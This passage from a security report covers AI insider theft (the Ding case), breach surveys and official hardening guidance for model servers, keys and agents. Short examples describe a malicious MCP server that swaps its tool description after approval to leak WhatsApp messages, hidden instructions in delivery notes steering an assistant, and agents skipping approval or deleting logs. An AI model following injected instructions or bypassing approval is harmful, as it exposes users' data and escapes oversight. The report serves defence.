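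According to the trial evidence described in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then began founding a company in China and told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

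The original indictment, from March 2024, alleged that Ding escaped notice by pasting text from Google's files into a note-taking program on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Software that looks for known confidential files leaving the network can miss text pasted into a new document. The uploads also went to a Google service, so the traffic may have looked more ordinary than uploads to a competitor's cloud.

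According to the same indictment, Google noticed a later upload in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said the files were a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google cut off his access only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The records needed to catch Ding had therefore existed for well over a year before anyone searched them.

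The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made it appear that Ding was working there while he was in China. A borrowed badge, like a shared password, no longer identifies the person using it.

Ding's access was part of his job, so a strong login would still have let him in. Removing his access promptly when he resigned would not have prevented the main uploads, which had ended at least seven months earlier. His standing access rights mattered more, and narrower or temporary rights might have reduced what he could collect. But an engineer who works on a supercomputer needs to read a great deal about it, and the public record doesn't show how much of the material Ding needed.

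The legal position has changed several times this year:

- In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.
- On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions and upheld the other seven, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.
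- On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) gives the additional fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.
- By mid-October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the US State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five Chinese entities.

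Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors had shown links to Chinese technology companies, which are distinct from the Chinese state. According to The Wire China, Ding's defence was that the files were personal notes and that no evidence showed him forwarding the secrets to anyone. A lack of evidence of forwarding is compatible with the surviving theft convictions, because a person can steal a trade secret without passing it on.

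Accounts of the case published before 20 August, including the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, therefore describe an espionage conviction that no longer stands.

### Which insiders the public hears about

Each of these cases became public for a reason that most insider incidents lack. A source told Bloomberg about the Mythos case. Millions of people could see Grok's odd replies, so xAI had to explain them. Elez's key was on a public website that GitGuardian scans continuously, and Ding's conduct led to criminal charges. An employer that catches an employee copying confidential prompts can dismiss the person quietly, and lawyers often have reasons to recommend that.

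Court records are also a biased sample, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring. The Ding record is still more dependable than a company's statement, since courts hear from both sides and test the evidence. According to The Wire China, the Justice Department made sure this case received as much publicity as possible. A theft with a possible link to a foreign government is more likely to get that treatment than one by an employee who takes the same files to a domestic competitor.

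Clumsy thieves are also easier to catch. When he overturned the espionage counts, Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that people in other cases behaved similarly but not quite as blatantly, since Ding advertised Google's technology while looking for investors. Google searched the old records only after learning of a public presentation, so a more discreet engineer with the same files might have gone undetected.

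The published cases can't show what share of breaches involve insiders, and that share depends on how insider involvement is defined. Investigators usually record the use of a stolen employee account as an outside attack. A contractor's excessive rights don't count as an incident until someone uses them, so the most common insider weakness may produce almost no reports.

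## Surveys of organisations

Incident reports can't show what share of organisations have had an AI system attacked. In surveys, hundreds of organisations answer the same questions in confidence, so the results can include some victims who publish nothing about the attack.

The best-known figures come from *Cost of a Data Breach*, a yearly study. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries it out, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. In the latest edition, IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of organisations had a breach targeting an AI model or application. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full study, puts the figure at 21%. Of those organisations, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, such as multi-factor authentication and role-based permissions. In the 2025 edition, the figures were 13% and 97%.

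### How Ponemon chooses organisations

Every organisation in the study has had a data breach. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon held 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions, or about six per organisation. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026. The previous year's interviewees included chief executives, IT staff and risk managers who knew about the breach and its costs. Ponemon recruits a new sample each year, matched to earlier ones by industry, number of staff and size of breach.

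IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records, such as personal, financial or medical data, at risk. Ponemon leaves out very small and very large breaches. Those it included in 2026 ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

These rules would exclude several of the best-known AI incidents. DeepSeek's open database held over a million log entries, which is above the upper limit, and the 29 keys stolen from Comet fall below the minimum. The thief in the METR case mainly took computing time, so a company that lost $600,000 in the same way might not count as breached. The study is likely to miss much of the trade in stolen model access.

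IBM also acknowledges that the sample isn't random, so margins of error don't apply, and that nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. It believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. IBM sells identity and encryption products, which the study associates with lower breach costs.

### The organisations behind the 97%

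In 2025, the 13% was 78 of 600 organisations, of which about 76 (97%) lacked proper access controls and two had them. In 2026, the 21% was about 126 of 602 organisations, of which about 116 (92%) lacked proper controls and ten had them. At the 2025 rate, about four of the 126 would have had them, so the apparent improvement from 97% to 92% amounts to about six organisations.

The rise from 13% to 21% doesn't show that a typical AI system became easier to attack, because more organisations may have had AI systems to breach, or more may have recognised that AI was involved. In 2025 a further 8% weren't sure whether their breach had involved an AI system.

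The 97% is also easy to misquote. One heading in the 2025 report describes it as the share of organisations "that reported an AI-related breach and lacked proper AI access controls", which sounds as if nearly every organisation in the study had such a breach. The executive summary applies the figure to the AI systems involved in the breaches, while the detailed findings apply it to the organisations that had them. These measures differ because an organisation can lack proper controls on one system and suffer a breach through another.

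### The missing comparison group

Even if the 92% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much access controls reduce the risk, because that also requires knowing how many organisations without an AI breach lacked the same controls.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that use AI, 100 have an AI breach, and 92 of those lacked proper controls. The table shows what happens as the share without controls among the other 900 changes.

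| Unbreached companies without controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92 of 542 (17%) | 8 of 458 (1.7%) |
| 92% | 92 of 920 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 97% | 92 of 965 (9.5%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |

A survey of the hundred breached companies would find that 92% lacked controls, regardless of how many unbreached companies also lack them. If half of the unbreached companies lack controls, companies with controls have about a tenth of the breach risk of companies without them. If 92% lack them, the risk is the same for both groups, and if 97% lack them, companies with controls have the higher risk.

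IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) allows a partial comparison. Only 40% of all 602 organisations in the study, or about 241, reported using access controls on AI models and data. If these were the same controls that IBM calls "proper", ten of the 241 (4%) had an AI breach, compared with 116 of the other 361 (32%).

The two questions probably measured different things, which could explain such a large difference. An organisation may have had some access controls and still said, after a break-in, that they weren't proper ones, because an attacker had got past them. If about 40 of the 116 were in that position, the difference would disappear.

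The comparison could also understate the benefit of controls. Organisations that don't use AI have no controls on it and can't have an AI breach, so they make the group without controls look safer than it is. And since all 602 organisations had a breach of some kind, the comparison leaves out any whose controls kept attackers out altogether.

### A survey that does compare

In December 2025, Teleport, a company that sells identity systems for computing infrastructure, commissioned a survey of 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. Teleport (2026) reports that 76% of organisations that gave AI systems excessive rights had an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the rights its task needed.

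Teleport doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but the overall incident rate of 59% allows an estimate. If every organisation belonged to one group or the other, about 146 had over-privileged AI and about 59 didn't. The 17% would then be about ten organisations. Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, even with groups this small.

The excessive rights may not have caused the incidents. The same person reported both, and companies often discover that a system had too many rights when they investigate an incident. Companies that give AI broad rights may also use it for more tasks, so more can go wrong.

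In Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% among the rest. Teleport treats this as a warning about overconfidence, but the confident organisations may have had more incidents because they had deployed more AI.

Incidents are loosely defined. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* (2026) reports that the 59% includes leaders who only strongly suspected an incident, and that "AI in infrastructure" covered everything from AI agents to compliance automation. The "4.5 times" in its title compares the shares of organisations with any incident, although InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) presents it as a count of incidents.

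Despite these faults, Teleport asked a more useful question than IBM did. Its result is consistent with least privilege working, and the survey would be worth repeating with incidents confirmed by someone other than the respondent.

### Machine identities and unapproved tools

In Teleport's survey, 67% of organisations relied on static credentials for AI systems, meaning keys or passwords that stay the same until someone changes them. In IBM's 2026 study, 46% said they secured the machine identities in their AI workflows. Both figures are consistent with the searches for leaked keys, which found many that still worked years later.

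The security company Sophos surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. Technobaboy's *71% of organizations faced identity breaches in the past year* (2026) reports that affected organisations had three identity breaches on average, and that most of the attacks involved human error or poor management of machine identities. These breaches didn't necessarily involve AI.

The 71% is much higher than the figure in an official survey of UK organisations. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, only 43% of businesses had noticed any breach or attack in the past year, even counting phishing messages. Size probably explains much of the difference. The UK survey represents all businesses, most of them tiny, and the figure for large businesses was 69%. Sophos also sells protection against the attacks it asked about,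 which gives it a reason to define them broadly.

DSIT's survey is useful because it includes organisations that had no breach. It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24% (about 7% of all businesses) had security practices to manage the risks of AI. The question covered any such practice, so the share that restricts access to AI systems could be lower.

Unapproved AI tools, often called shadow AI, are a separate access problem. If an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot through a personal account, the employer can't control the login or close the account when the employee leaves. In IBM's study, the share of organisations with a security incident involving such tools rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. Some of this rise may come from better detection or wider familiarity with the term. But only 29% of organisations in 2026 reported regular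 audits for unapproved AI, so others may have had incidents without knowing.

### What people report and what systems record

Surveys are limited to what people know about their organisation and are willing to say, but a cloud security company can look at what its customers' systems are running. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) draws on configuration records from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments in 2025. At least 90% of them ran self-hosted AI software, 81% used AI services managed by a provider, and 63% had self-hosted models. The report's web page mistakenly gives the 90% figure for self-hosted models.

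Such records can reveal AI that nobody in the organisation would mention to an interviewer. Of the organisations with self-hosted models, 18% had only models bundled with other companies' software. That is about 11% of all the organisations in the data, and some of them may not know they have a model. In an earlier survey of 96 organisations, Wiz's *AI Is Everywhere—But Security Teams Are Still Catching Up*, 87% said their teams used AI services, and a quarter of respondents couldn't see which ones were running in their own environment.

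The records have their own weakness, since finding software on a system doesn't show that anyone uses it. Wiz also switches between "environments" and "organizations" when it gives these percentages, though a large company may have many environments. It describes its figures as lower bounds for the systems it sees and warns against reading them as global adoption rates. The same caution applies to *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), which uses records from more than 1,200 organisations on the platform of Orca, another cloud security company.

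Wiz's data also provide a rough check on the internet scans. Wiz found MCP servers in 80% of environments, and 5% of those environments (4% of the total) had at least one facing the internet. (SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) applies the 5% to all environments.) "Hundreds of thousands" of environments means at least 200,000, so at least 8,000 had an internet-facing MCP server. That is at least as many as the 7,973 live servers that Zhou and colleagues found across the whole internet. Their search probably missed many servers, although Wiz may also have counted some that refuse connections from unfamiliar addresses.

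### Whom each sample leaves out

| Source | Who is in the sample | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 organisations with a data breach | Organisations with no known breach, or with a very small or very large one |
| Teleport | 205 leaders at organisations with 500 or more staff | Small organisations |
| Sophos, as reported by Technobaboy | 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries | Organisations too small to have such a leader |
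| DSIT | A representative sample of UK businesses and charities | Organisations in other countries |
| Wiz | Cloud environments that Wiz can see | Home computers, office servers and other companies' clouds |

Estimates of what a breach costs can depend heavily on which incidents a survey includes. The average breach in IBM's 2026 study cost $4.99 million. In DSIT's UK survey, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and the most expensive 5% of cases started at £4,000. Both results can be right, because IBM averages serious losses of data, while DSIT's figure includes every phishing message that somebody noticed and deleted.

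None of these samples includes the hobbyist with an open model server at home, though internet scans do reach such machines.

### Agreement with scans and incidents

In both the surveys and the incident reports, attackers often get in through faults in the systems around a model. In IBM's 2026 study, the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (also 27%), or about 34 organisations each. The faults in METR's dashboard, DeepSeek's database and the hiring chatbot's login were also in the surrounding systems. A trend is harder to establish, because the 2025 report didn't list cloud configuration as a cause.

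Some of the survey answers are harder to believe. In 2025, 24% of the organisations that had an AI incident, or about 19, reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. None of the published incidents described in earlier sections involved it. Victims may have kept such attacks quiet, but it seems more likely that some respondents chose the term from a list without being familiar with it.

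IBM's figures also suggest that published incidents overstate how often well-meaning outsiders discover breaches. In the 2025 study, organisations' own security teams and tools found 50% of breaches, well-meaning third parties found 31%, and attackers revealed the other 19%. Breaches that began with stolen credentials took an average of 186 days to identify, much longer than METR's three weeks.

Percentages from surveys can't be compared with those from scans. IBM's 92% is a share of organisations that had an AI breach, while the scan percentages are shares of servers. A company with fifty open servers counts once in a survey and fifty times in a scan.

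## Guidance on hardening, and how each control works

Government agencies and standards bodies have published advice on hardening that covers most of the faults described so far. Hardening means removing unneeded ways into a system and adding checks to the ones that remain.

### The main documents

The usual starting point is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use their own machines or a private cloud to run a model someone else developed. Much of its advice would suit any important server, but it adds measures for AI, such as extra protection for the model's weights.

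The agencies exclude organisations that only use AI systems others have deployed. A company that calls a commercial model with an API key is therefore outside the guide's scope, although many victims of LLMjacking are in that position. In its announcement, the NSA (2024) says the guide is for defence contractors and owners of national security systems. The guide also came out seven months before MCP, so it has no advice on MCP servers.

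RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is easier to use as a checklist, because it gives a short reason for each control. It also matches controls to threats from OWASP's lists, though some matches are loose. For example, it lists firewalls, gateways and network segmentation as protection against "broken object level authorization", OWASP's name for the fault in McHire's API. An ordinary firewall would have let those requests through, since they came from a logged-in account by the normal route. The reliable remedy is to check that the account has permission to access each record it requests.

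In December 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI published a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. It has 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. For most of them, it assigns the main responsibility to the developer who creates or adapts a model, the system operator who puts it into service, or the data custodian who controls permissions on the data.

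Guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, followed in 2026. Six agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NSA (2026) released on 30 April. In May the NSA added *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which covers tool servers. NIST published a draft paper in February made up mostly of questions, and it is still working on the answers.

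### Which of them are binding

None of these documents binds an ordinary company by itself. The agencies offer best practices, and NIST's draft is a request for comments.

Although ETSI's standard often uses "shall", as laws do, its requirements apply only to organisations that want to claim they meet it. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The duty to publish or endorse the standard by 30 September 2026 fell on national standards bodies, not companies. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry in Estonia's national catalogue, lists no related directives or regulations, so meeting the standard doesn't automatically show that a company has complied with an EU law.

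A contract can make any of this binding, for example if the retailer requires its AI supplier to meet ETSI's standard. General laws also apply regardless of the guidance, so a company that leaves customer records on an open server can't defend itself by saying that the advice on MCP was voluntary. ETSI points out that everyone in the supply chain may have duties under data protection law, and that developers and operators may count as providers or deployers under the EU's AI Act.

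### Keeping a private service private

The surest way to protect a model server from strangers is to make it unreachable from the internet. The server listens only on an internal address, and a firewall drops connections from outside the internal network. The NSA recommends firewalls with allow lists, which block every connection except those an administrator has named. A deny list blocks only the connections named on it, so if a colleague later starts a second program on the same machine, that program may be exposed. An allow list keeps the new program private without anyone changing the rules. Staff who work elsewhere can connect through a virtual private network, which checks their login before their computer can reach any internal address.

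Firewalls and proxies can restrict outgoing traffic as well. For tool servers, the NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only listed addresses and methods. Several of the attacks described earlier depend on the victim's server sending data out. The Ollama flaw, for instance, leaked memory only when the server uploaded a model to the attacker's registry. RAND also recommends limiting which internal services a language model can reach, so that an attacker can't use the model to fetch a cloud role's credentials.

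A private network does not protect against someone who is already inside it. The agencies therefore recommend "zero trust", which means designing systems on the assumption that a breach has happened or will happen. In the retailer's case, the gateway would require a valid key from the web server even though both are in the same data centre.

For the same reason, every endpoint needs a login. The NSA tells operators to require authentication and authorisation on any API that an AI system exposes, and to encrypt the connection. Operators who follow this advice can still miss endpoints. For example, vLLM's key protects only some of them. Operators can address this by placing a proxy in front of the server. The proxy checks the credential, then forwards only requests for paths that the application uses, so an endpoint added by a software update stays closed until someone opens it. The operator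 can test this from outside by requesting each path without a credential and confirming that the proxy refuses.

The timing of the check also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an invented but realistic company whose AI agent handles support tickets. The system checks the agent's permissions once, when the agent starts, and stores the result. An attacker then takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the system relies on the stored approval, the attacker can call account-management functions that should need a new check each time, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request is slower, but a change in someone's rights then takes effect at once.

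Safe defaults protect people who never read the manual. A program with safe defaults starts with its login switched on and listens only on its own machine. It also fails closed, meaning that it doesn't start if it can't find its login settings. METR's dashboard failed open instead. A developer can test for this fault in a few minutes by removing the login settings from a test copy and checking that the program doesn't start. If an AI model wrote the code, the test is worth repeating after each change, because an unrelated edit can remove the login.

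An inventory is a list of every model, server, tool and key, with an owner for each. ETSI requires one that also records the connections between the items. An inventory doesn't secure anything by itself, but it makes a scan of the organisation's own network much more useful, because anything the scan finds that isn't on the list needs an explanation. The NSA recommends regular scans for MCP servers that have no login, contain known flaws, were never approved or have unrestricted internet connections. It adds that these servers can change ports, so an administrator should compare each scan with the last one. A scan of the office network would still miss a server that a researcher has rented elsewhere, as happened at METR. The organisation could look for such servers by checking cloud bills, or by watching certificate logs for its own domain names, as attackers do.

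Services that have to be public belong in an isolated environment, with separate machines, accounts and databases that hold only what the public may see. The NSA suggests sorting tools by the sensitivity of their data. A weather tool can sit with other public tools, while a tool that reads health records goes in a separate zone under tighter control. The NSA's guidance also describes how this separation can weaken over time. A developer puts a harmless weather server online without restrictions, and someone later adapts it to look up the people or equipment at a location. The server now exposes sensitive data but still has no restrictions. An inventory of the data each server can reach can help reviewers notice the change.

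### Making a stolen credential less useful

Multi-factor authentication is the standard protection for users' passwords, and the NSA asks for a phishing-resistant kind. Codes from a phone don't qualify, because a fake login page can collect the code and pass it on to the real site within seconds. With a security key or passkey, the user's device signs a challenge that is tied to the real site's address, so a fake site can't use the signature. The user also has no login code to read out or type in by mistake.

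MFA doesn't protect the token that the user's browser or program holds after login. In September 2026, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting these tokens from attackers (NIST, 2026). The guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs (Jadhav, 2026).

Programs can't use a passkey on someone's phone, so they need other protection. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate recommend replacing fixed secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. The program has to prove its identity to the service that issues these credentials without already holding a fixed secret. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft paper, lists one way to do this, a framework called SPIFFE. Software on the machine checks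 which program is asking and where it is running, and gives it a cryptographic identity. The program uses that identity to get access and renews it automatically.

Short-lived credentials prevent attackers from using old leaks, because a key that expired within hours of being issued won't work years later. They do much less against an attacker who controls the machine and can request a new credential whenever the old one expires.

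Another option is a credential that a thief can't reuse after reading the traffic or the logs. In mutual TLS, which the agencies recommend for connections between agents and services, both sides prove that they hold a private key without sending it. Mutual TLS identifies the two ends of a connection but doesn't leave a signed record of each message, so it doesn't ensure "non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message, although the agencies say it does. Signing each message provides that record, and the NSA recommends this for sensitive MCP traffic, with an expiry time in each message so that an attacker can't record it and send it again later.

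Many services accept only a fixed key, which the owner has to store. A secrets manager keeps keys encrypted, releases them only to approved programs and records each release. This keeps keys out of source code and lets the owner replace a key in one place instead of searching for copies. For the most valuable keys, the NSA recommends a hardware security module, a device that can decrypt data without revealing the decryption key. Neither tool protects a key once a running program has it in memory, which is where attackers on Wiz's decoys found LiteLLM's master key.

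Narrow scopes limit what a thief can do with a stolen key that still works. RAND recommends giving each application its own token with the minimum rights. If one leaks, the owner can revoke it without stopping the other applications, and the logs show where the leak came from. In an NSA example of overly broad scopes, users of the MCP server for GitHub gave its tools blanket access to act for them, which could cover both private and public projects. Attackers who controlled a tool could read code from a private project and publish it in a public one. A read-only token, or one limited to a single project, would have prevented this.

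### What a spending cap changes

The cost of a stolen model key depends on how fast the thief spends and how long the key works:

loss ≤ daily rate × days until revocation

A daily cap limits how much a thief can spend each day, so if the thief would spend more than the cap, the cap replaces the daily rate in the formula. The thief in the METR case used about $28,600 of credits a day for three weeks. The table compares that rate with a cap of $1,000 a day.

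| Days until revocation | Loss without a cap | Most the thief could spend with a $1,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28,600 | $1,000 |
| 7 | $200,200 | $7,000 |
| 21 | $600,600 | $21,000 |

Over three weeks, the cap would reduce the loss by about 96%. An owner with this cap could take four weeks to notice the theft and still lose slightly less than an uncapped owner who noticed after one day. The cap also tends to shorten the theft, because legitimate requests on the same key start to fail once the thief has used up the day's allowance, and somebody will probably investigate.

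The calculation assumes that the provider stops the key at exactly $1,000. Usage figures often arrive late, and the thief can keep spending until they do. With a one-hour delay, a thief at METR's rate would spend up to about $1,200 more each day, so the three-week maximum would be roughly $46,000, still a small fraction of $600,000. But if the thief spends $100,000 a day, a rate Google saw in some cases, an hour's delay adds over $4,000.

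The cap must also cover the whole account. If it applies to each key separately, a thief who can create ten keys can spend ten times as much. A thief who takes over an administrator's account may be able to raise or remove the cap, so the right to change it should belong to a different account from the one that issues keys.

A rate limit is a poor replacement for a spending cap because requests vary so much in price. A limit of 100 requests a minute allows 144,000 a day, which would cost $1,440 at one cent each and $144,000 at a dollar each. Official guidance has little on this subject. ETSI gives rate limits as an example of how to protect an API, mainly against people who want to copy or poison the model, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting the resources an agent uses. Neither mentions a spending cap, although it is probably the cheapest protection against LLMjacking.

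METR couldn't set a limit on the kind of key it lost. An organisation in that position can impose its own limits by keeping the provider's key on a gateway and giving researchers virtual keys with budgets. If a researcher's server leaks its virtual key, the thief can spend only up to that key's budget.

A spending cap limits only the cost of a theft. A thief can still read uploaded files, or ask a restricted model a few questions, for a few dollars.

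### Limiting what insiders can do

Role-based access control gives rights to roles instead of individuals. The retailer might define a role for customer-service staff that can read orders and another for managers that can also issue refunds. When somebody changes jobs, the administrator changes their role, which changes their rights. This system is simple to check because anyone can read the list of what each role allows.

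Roles are coarse, however. An employee in customer service can read every order, though the day's work may involve only thirty. Attribute-based access control, which the NSA prefers where it is feasible, decides each request from facts about the person, the record and the situation. A rule might let an employee read an order only if that customer has an open enquiry assigned to that employee. A similar rule would have stopped McHire's API from showing one restaurant's applicants to another. These decisions depend on accurate facts, though. If staff forget to close enquiries, access builds up again, and it becomes hard to tell who can read a particular record.

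Administrators need extra protection because they can change everyone else's rights. The NSA recommends separating them from ordinary users and requiring administrators to use MFA and a privileged access workstation. This is a computer used only for administrative work, with no email or general web browsing. Malware usually arrives through email or browsing, so a separate workstation keeps administrators' passwords and sessions off the computer that an attacker is most likely to infect. By contrast, Paradox's developer had logins to customers' systems on a computer that malware could reach.

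For model weights, the NSA recommends two-person control, in which no one can get access without a second authorised person. This control also suits system prompts, the master key and the spending cap. The system has to enforce the second approval, and xAI's system didn't when someone changed Grok's prompt. Even with enforcement, a busy reviewer may approve a change without reading it.

ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail of how they manage prompts, models and datasets. For system prompts this takes almost no extra work, because programmers already use version control systems, which record each change.

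Finally, someone has to remove access when people leave. Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard that lets one system create, change and delete accounts in many others. When the personnel department records a departure, the person's accounts close in every system that supports the standard. Contractors often aren't in the personnel system, so their accounts should have an end date from the start. A contractor who stays longer than planned will ask for an extension, but nobody can be relied on to ask for a forgotten account to be removed. API keys that the person created or copied may still work after the account closes, so the administrator has to revoke them separately.

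### Noticing misuse

The NSA recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and setting up automatic alerts. Its MCP guidance recommends recording the exact parameters of each tool call, the identities involved and, where possible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint of the data. An investigator who has a suspected stolen file can hash it and check whether a tool returned that file, without the log having to contain it.

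Complete logs are worth stealing, and the database that DeepSeek left open was a log. One solution is to split the records. The first log holds the account, time, model, network address and amount of text, which is enough to reveal most theft of model access, and security staff can search it freely. The text of the conversations goes into a second log, encrypted and with a short retention period, or is not kept at all.

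An intruder will want to delete the evidence, so logs need to be stored where the intruder can't change them. The NSA recommends backup storage that nobody can alter. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping agents in environments from which they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted.

Logs help only if someone looks at them. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for over a year before anyone searched them. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an operator can meet that part of the standard without ever reading them.

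Alerts automate this reading. The simplest kind fires when use passes a fixed level, which works for the retailer because its staff ask about the same number of questions every day. It works badly for an organisation like METR, whose normal use rises and falls with its evaluations. An alert there could compare spending with the list of evaluations that are supposed to be running. Signals unrelated to volume are also useful, such as a key's first request from a new country, its first use of an expensive model, or a series of requests for a single token. Each can have an innocent explanation, and people who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

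An attempt to use a canary credential stored beside the real keys probably means that someone has copied the whole collection. The attempt should trigger an alert to a system that can act on it. The NSA recommends having a way to block a suspicious user immediately and, in a major incident, to cut all incoming connections to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives similar advice for agents, including a mechanism to interrupt or halt them.

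### An identity for each agent

AI agents make access control harder because they act on someone else's behalf. When the retailer's assistant looks up a parcel, the database needs a rule for whether to apply the assistant's access rights or those of the person it is acting for.

The quick solution is to let the agent log in as the employee. The agent then has all the employee's rights, including many it doesn't need, and no one can tell from the logs which of the two took an action. Another quick solution is to give the agent one powerful account of its own, which it uses for everyone. Any user can then get the agent to do things they aren't authorized to do themselves, just by asking, which is the confused deputy problem again.

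The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. An insider with no special rights asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because it has permission to do so and nothing checks whether the insider does.

The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys, and that services refuse any agent or key missing from a central register. Booth and colleagues add that the system should link the agent to the user it acts for. A service can then see both names on a request. The sensible rule is to allow an action only if the user may do it, the agent may do it and the task needs it. For a question about one parcel, this might give:

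| Action | Employee may | Assistant may | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read other customers' orders | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read supplier contracts | No | Yes, for purchasing staff | No | Refused |

The second row limits the damage if a customer has hidden instructions in a delivery note. The model may follow them and try to query other orders, but the database rejects the query.

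The third column is the hardest to fill in because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, while a conventional program makes the same few requests every time. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and they leave the question open. A partial answer is to start the agent with very little access and let it request more for a limited time, with a person approving anything serious. The agencies recommend this kind of temporary credential for high-impact actions. They also say that the system's designers must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision can wrongly conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

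Approval has weaknesses too. People who see twenty requests an hour stop reading them. A tool can also change after the user has approved it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to a system that also had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server provided a harmless description of its tool at installation, then replaced it with a malicious one after the second use. The new description caused the client to expose the user's messages. A client could detect such a switch by storing a hash of the approved description and asking for approval again if the description changes.

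Agents can also create other agents. If each one passes on all its rights, an agent with a minor task may end up with the rights of the administrator who started the first agent. The agencies therefore want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

Some of the recommended controls check less than they seem to. For example, the agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. This detects a program that an attacker has replaced, but not prompt injection, because an agent that follows injected instructions is still running the code its developer wrote.

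The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until methods and standards improve. Taken literally, this would rule out the retailer's assistant, which reads customers' names and addresses. Many companies won't accept that, and it isn't clear that they should if the assistant can read only one order at a time and change nothing. CISA (2026) is less strict in its own summary, which advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

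NIST's work may eventually produce more practical instructions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST has since published blog posts on the subject, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The planned project covers agents that a company runs on its own systems and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

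### What the controls cost

Every control described here takes someone's time, and the benefit often goes to someone else. A researcher who wants to show colleagues a new dashboard can put it online in ten minutes, but with a security review it may take a week.

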